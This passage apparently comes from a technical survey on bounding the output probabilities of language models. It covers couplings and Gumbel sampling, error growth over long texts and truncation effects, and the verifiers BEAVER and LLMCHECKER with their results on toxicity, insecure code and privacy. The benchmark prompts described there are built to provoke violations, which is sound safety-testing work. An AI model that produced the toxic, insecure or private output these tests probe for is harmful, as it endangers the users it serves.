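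For example, let p be (1/2, 1/2, 0) and q be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The second run keeps the first run's token with probability 2/3 and otherwise switches to the third token. Each token then has probability 1/3 in the second run, as required, and the runs agree two thirds of the time. No coupling can make them agree more often, because the first two tokens together are more probable under p than under q by D = 1/3, so at least a third of the time the first run must draw one of them while the second run draws the third token.

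This procedure requires the second run to have access to the first run's distribution. Two servers that answer the same prompt at different times usually share at most a random seed. Using the same u in both runs, as in the opening example, can make the draws disagree much more often than the best coupling would. If four tokens have a probability of 0.25 each and 0.01 of probability moves from the first token to the last, all three boundaries between segments shift by 0.01. The draws then disagree with probability 0.03, although D is 0.01.

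Gumbel sampling fixes this by giving every token its own random number u_i between 0 and 1, which both runs share. Each run adds the noise −ln(−ln u_i) to z_i/τ and returns the token with the highest total. This follows the softmax distribution exactly, so a random draw can be an argmax over noisy scores. The guarantee is that the two runs agree with probability at least

(1 − D)/(1 + D),

which is always at least 1 − 2D. For D = 0.01, this is 0.980, compared with 0.990 for the best coupling. In the example with three tokens the guarantee is only 1/2, but Gumbel sampling actually reaches the optimal 2/3. Daliri and colleagues also give a short proof that no method without communication can improve on the guarantee for all pairs of distributions.

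If logits move by at most η, inserting D = tanh(η/2τ) turns the guarantee into exp(−η/τ).

Daliri and colleagues developed this method for speculative decoding, in which a small network proposes tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. With the usual procedure, switching to a different small network can change the text even if the seed stays the same. With Gumbel noise, the text depends only on the large model and the seed. In their experiments, the large model accepted nearly as many proposals as with the usual procedure.

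### How the difference grows over a text

As long as two runs have produced the same text, their next-token distributions are within D of each other. The best coupling at every step therefore keeps n tokens identical with probability at least (1 − D)ⁿ, so the outputs differ with probability at most

1 − (1 − D)ⁿ.

With η = 0.02 and τ = 1, D is 0.01, and the probability that a 200-token output differs can be as high as 0.87. Reducing η to 0.0002 lowers that limit to 0.02. Under shared Gumbel noise, the limits for these two values of η are 0.98 and 0.04.

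The formula with the best coupling also limits how much the probability of any property of the text can change. If a model writes an insecure program with probability 0.05, changing its logits by at most 0.0002 can raise that probability to at most 0.07 over 200 tokens.

As in greedy decoding, the bound on the logits no longer applies after the first disagreement. But here η must hold for every text the model might have generated so far, whereas greedy decoding requires a proof along only one text.

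The worst case assumes that every step is as sensitive as possible. If one token had a probability of 0.99 at every step, the limit for 200 tokens and η = 0.02 would fall from 0.87 to 0.08. But real rounding errors can be much larger than 0.02. In the MarginGate calibration runs, logits in 16-bit arithmetic changed by up to 0.91. If a change that large could happen at every step, D would be 0.43 and the limit would exceed 0.9 after five tokens.

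### Truncation puts the jumps back

Many programs discard unlikely tokens before sampling one. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p truncation, or nucleus sampling, keeps tokens in order of decreasing probability until their total probability is at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and k = 2, the two kept tokens have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 after rescaling. A tiny change that reverses the order of the tied tokens moves the 1/3 from one to the other. As with a switch of experts, the swap can move at most 1/k of the total probability, or 0.05 for k = 20.

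Top-p can also jump without a tie. Suppose p = 0.9 and the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first two add up to exactly 0.9, so the program drops the third and rescales the others to 0.667 and 0.333. If the second probability falls to 0.2999, the first two add up to less than 0.9, so the program keeps all three and the third token's probability jumps from 0 to about 0.1.

As long as the set of kept tokens stays the same, the truncated distribution is a softmax over their logits, so the bound tanh(η/2τ) still applies. For top-k, the gap certificate for sets guarantees that the set stays the same when the logits at ranks k and k + 1 are more than 2η apart. Top-p needs the same gap at its cutoff. In addition, the probabilities of the kept tokens before rescaling must sum to at least p + D, and to less than p − D without the last token. If a step fails these checks, its distribution can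 jump, and a jump of 0.1 adds about as much to the bound for the whole text as ten ordinary steps with D = 0.01.

### Splitting the outputs into cases

These bounds compare two distributions, but a verifier can also assess how likely one model is to give an acceptable answer to one prompt. The possible answers form a tree whose root is the empty text and whose branches each add one token. The probability of a text is the product of the token probabilities along its path. With 150,000 tokens to choose from at each step, the tree is too large to list in full, but a small part of it often holds most of the probability.

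Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use this for a verifier of the same name. It needs the model's token probabilities and a program, the oracle, that decides whether a complete answer satisfies the property. The verifier starts with the empty text as the only leaf of the tree and repeats these steps:

1. It selects the unresolved leaf with the highest probability.
2. If that text is incomplete, it runs the model once and adds a leaf for every possible next token.
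3. If the answer is complete, it runs the oracle and marks the leaf as satisfying or violating.

At any time, the probability of a satisfying answer is at least the total probability of the satisfying leaves and at most 1 minus the total probability of the violating leaves. The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the unresolved leaves.

For example, suppose a model writes a command to list files, and its answer must not contain "rm", which deletes them. The first run of the model gives "ls" a probability of 0.75, "rm" 0.10, and all other tokens a total of 0.15. A second run, with "ls" as the first token, gives a probability of 0.8 that the answer ends there, so "ls" is a complete, satisfying answer with probability 0.75 · 0.8 = 0.6. Longer answers that begin with "ls" have a total probability of 0.15. Every answer that begins with "rm" violates the property, so the verifier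 can mark that branch as violating without exploring it. The totals are then 0.6 satisfying, 0.1 violating and 0.3 unresolved, so the true probability of satisfying the property lies between 0.6 and 0.9.

The bounds are sound after every step, because each possible answer either is a resolved leaf or belongs to exactly one unresolved branch. More steps can only narrow the bounds. To save memory, BEAVER drops very unlikely tokens, but it adds their probability to the upper bound as if they all led to satisfying answers.

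Marking a whole branch early is valid only if later tokens can't undo a violation. In a similar example by Wadhwa and colleagues, early marking lowers the upper bound from 0.91 to 0.83 and avoids three of eight model runs.

BEAVER stops when every unresolved leaf has a probability of at most a chosen tolerance ε. It expands the most probable leaf first, which requires the fewest possible model runs. A text is never more probable than its own beginning, so any verifier with this stopping rule must expand every incomplete text with a probability above ε, and BEAVER expands only those.

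### BEAVER's results

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks with 300 prompts each. Every prompt combined a request with instructions meant to provoke a violation. In the privacy task, the answer must not contain any of 3,294 email addresses from Enron's leaked correspondence. In the code task, a rule-based detector must find no insecure pattern in a C or C++ completion. In the toxicity task, a classifier must score every part of the answer below 0.5 for toxicity. Answers were at most 16 tokens long in the privacy task and 32 in the others.

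A prompt counts as risky if an answer satisfies the property with a probability below 0.9, and as safe otherwise. If the bounds lie on both sides of 0.9, the prompt is undecided. The baseline draws complete answers at random and adds the exact probability of each new one to the satisfying or violating total, so its bounds are also sound. Both methods can run the model up to 2,500 times per prompt for code and toxicity.

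| Model | Code: risky / safe / open | Code: open with baseline | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: open with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 183 | 54 / 142 / 104 | 158 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 174 | 281 / 1 / 18 | 248 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 207 | 262 / 0 / 38 | 268 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 176 | 93 / 74 / 133 | 232 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 149 | 279 / 1 / 20 | 266 |

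On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the baseline, which used 4.4 times as many model runs. On code, BEAVER certified only 1.2 times as many, and the baseline used only 1.5 times as many runs. In the privacy task, where answers are short, both methods gave nearly the same results, but the baseline needed 13 times as many runs. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt in the code and toxicity tasks.

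BEAVER's search order explains little of its advantage over the baseline on toxicity. When Wadhwa and colleagues chose leaves to expand at random, in proportion to their probability, BEAVER found 283 risky prompts for Gemma-3-12B instead of 281, but needed 2.4 times as many runs. The baseline found 52. Much of this gap probably arises because the baseline counts only one complete answer at a time, while BEAVER can count every continuation of a toxic beginning at once.

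The baseline must also prove its result with certainty, which is a strict requirement for a sampling method. With 2,500 runs, it can draw about 78 answers of 32 tokens each. If 40 of them were toxic, a statistical test would leave almost no doubt that the probability of a violation exceeds 10%, but it would not prove this with certainty.

### Rare violations and long answers

Sampling is weakest when violations are rare. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that if no sampled answer is harmful, the statistical lower bound on the probability of harm is zero. With 1,000 harmless samples, the upper bound is about 0.5% at 99% confidence. Their method searches the same kind of tree but steers the search towards harmful answers, using a direction in the model's internal vectors that distinguishes them from harmless ones.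 The resulting bound is sound even if the steering is wrong, because the method adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers it finds.

This gives a lower bound on harm, so it can show that a prompt is risky but never that it is safe. On 50 prompts per task, Wadhwa and colleagues found that their own implementation of the method certified fewer risky prompts than BEAVER. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, it certified 20 and BEAVER certified 47. The risk threshold was 10%, so this comparison is little evidence about very rare harm. The tolerance in these tests was 0.001, so BEAVER would normally not resolve a single harmful answer with a probability of one in a million.

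Longer answers spread the probability over more texts. Even if the model gives its preferred token a probability of 0.8 at every step, the probability of the most likely text falls below 0.001 after 31 tokens. Safe answers are often the hardest to certify because a model can phrase a refusal in many ways, each with a small probability.

Wadhwa and colleagues encountered this with models that write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning is too long for the tree, so they sampled 50 reasoning texts for each of ten prompts per task and verified only the answer that followed each text. In the toxicity task, 301 of the reasoning texts from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking contained a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could certify only one of the resulting answer distributions as safe. In the code task, the draft code in 164 reasoning texts passed the detector, but BEAVER certified the answers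 that followed 80 of them as risky. In the cases they inspected, the draft had passed only because it stopped before the insecure line.

### Which distribution the bounds cover

BEAVER's main results hold for temperature 1 without truncation. Other settings define different distributions, so they need their own verification. This is usually easier because these settings concentrate the probability on fewer texts. For Qwen3-4B on code, BEAVER left 144 prompts undecided at temperature 1, but only 9 at temperature 0.7 with p = 0.8 and k = 20. Greedy decoding produces a single text per prompt, so it leaves none undecided, and the number of risky prompts is 85 instead of 103.

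The bounds also depend on arithmetic. 3 to 6 of the 300 verdicts changed between repeated runs with the same settings because the server returned slightly different probabilities. The growth formula gives the amount by which to widen the bounds if the deployed model's logits may differ from the verified ones. For 32 tokens at temperature 1, each bound must move outward by 0.275 if η = 0.02 and by 0.003 if η = 0.0002.

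### Temporal properties on a truncated tree

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, check such trees with the tool LLMCHECKER. It treats text generation as a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. Each state is a text paired with a number, such as a sentiment score. Users write the properties to check in PCTL, a logic for statements about probability and time, such as "the score eventually reaches 30 with probability at least 0.1" or "the score always stays above 50". *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) applies the same logic to harmful outputs.

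For each text, LLMCHECKER keeps the most probable next tokens until their total probability reaches α or it has kept k tokens. It assigns the remaining probability to an extra state where generation stops, instead of rescaling the kept probabilities as top-p truncation does. A standard model checker then computes the exact answer for this smaller system.

The answer is exact only for the truncated tree. If α = 0.8, truncation can remove up to a fifth of the probability at every step, so as little as 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 may remain after five tokens. The table shows three of Gross and colleagues' results and the highest true probability that α allows for each.

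| Property of the continuation | Model | α / k / tokens | Result | Could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More male than female terms after "The player won because" | Mistral-7B | 0.8 / 15 / 5 | 0.0365 | 0.71 |
| Close match with the novel after "Lolita, light of my life," | Gemma-7B | 0.9 / 5 / 5 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Positive sentiment after "The exam was" | Gemma-7B | 0.9 / 5 / 4 | 0.10 | 0.44 |

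If the k-token limit applies before the total reaches α, even more probability is missing. A result of zero therefore doesn't prove that the model never produces such a text. For these "eventually" properties the result is a sound lower bound. LLMCHECKER could easily provide an upper bound too, by having the model checker compute the probability of reaching one of the extra states and adding it to the result, much as BEAVER does with its unresolved leaves.

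For an "always" property, the result is a lower bound if the value that the tool assigns to the extra states violates the property, and an upper bound if that value satisfies it.

Truncation also left the tree large. The Mistral-7B query took more than 13 hours for five tokens and produced 255,085 states. LLMCHECKER expands every kept branch to the full length, however improbable it becomes, whereas BEAVER stops once it reaches the tolerance.

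PCTL can express some questions that an oracle can't answer from the finished text, such as whether the model ever reaches a point from which a violation is likely. But Gross and colleagues' experiments test only whether a property eventually or always holds along a text. An oracle can decide this from the finished text, as BEAVER's toxicity check does by scoring every prefix.

### One prompt at a time

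Both tools verify specific prompts rather than a region of inputs. Changing one word of the prompt changes the probabilities throughout the tree, so the old bounds no longer apply. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with synonyms such as "athlete" and "contestant", the probability of male terms clearly changed.

Wadhwa and colleagues use statistics to extend their results to larger collections of prompts. For each task, they drew the 300 prompts at random from a fixed collection of 4,096 to 10,000. For Llama-3.3-70B, 279 of the 300 toxicity prompts were risky, so with 95% confidence at least 89.5% of that collection is risky. This estimates how common risky prompts are in the collection, but it doesn't certify any untested prompt.

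*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) includes the prompt in the tree as a random text that comes before the answer. An exact bound over such a tree would average over its prompts, so a rare prompt that always leads to a violation would hardly affect it. A guarantee for every prompt in a region requires a bound on the worst one. The total variation bound can provide this if some η covers every permitted change to the prompt, but η would have to be very small for the guarantee to remain useful over a long answer.
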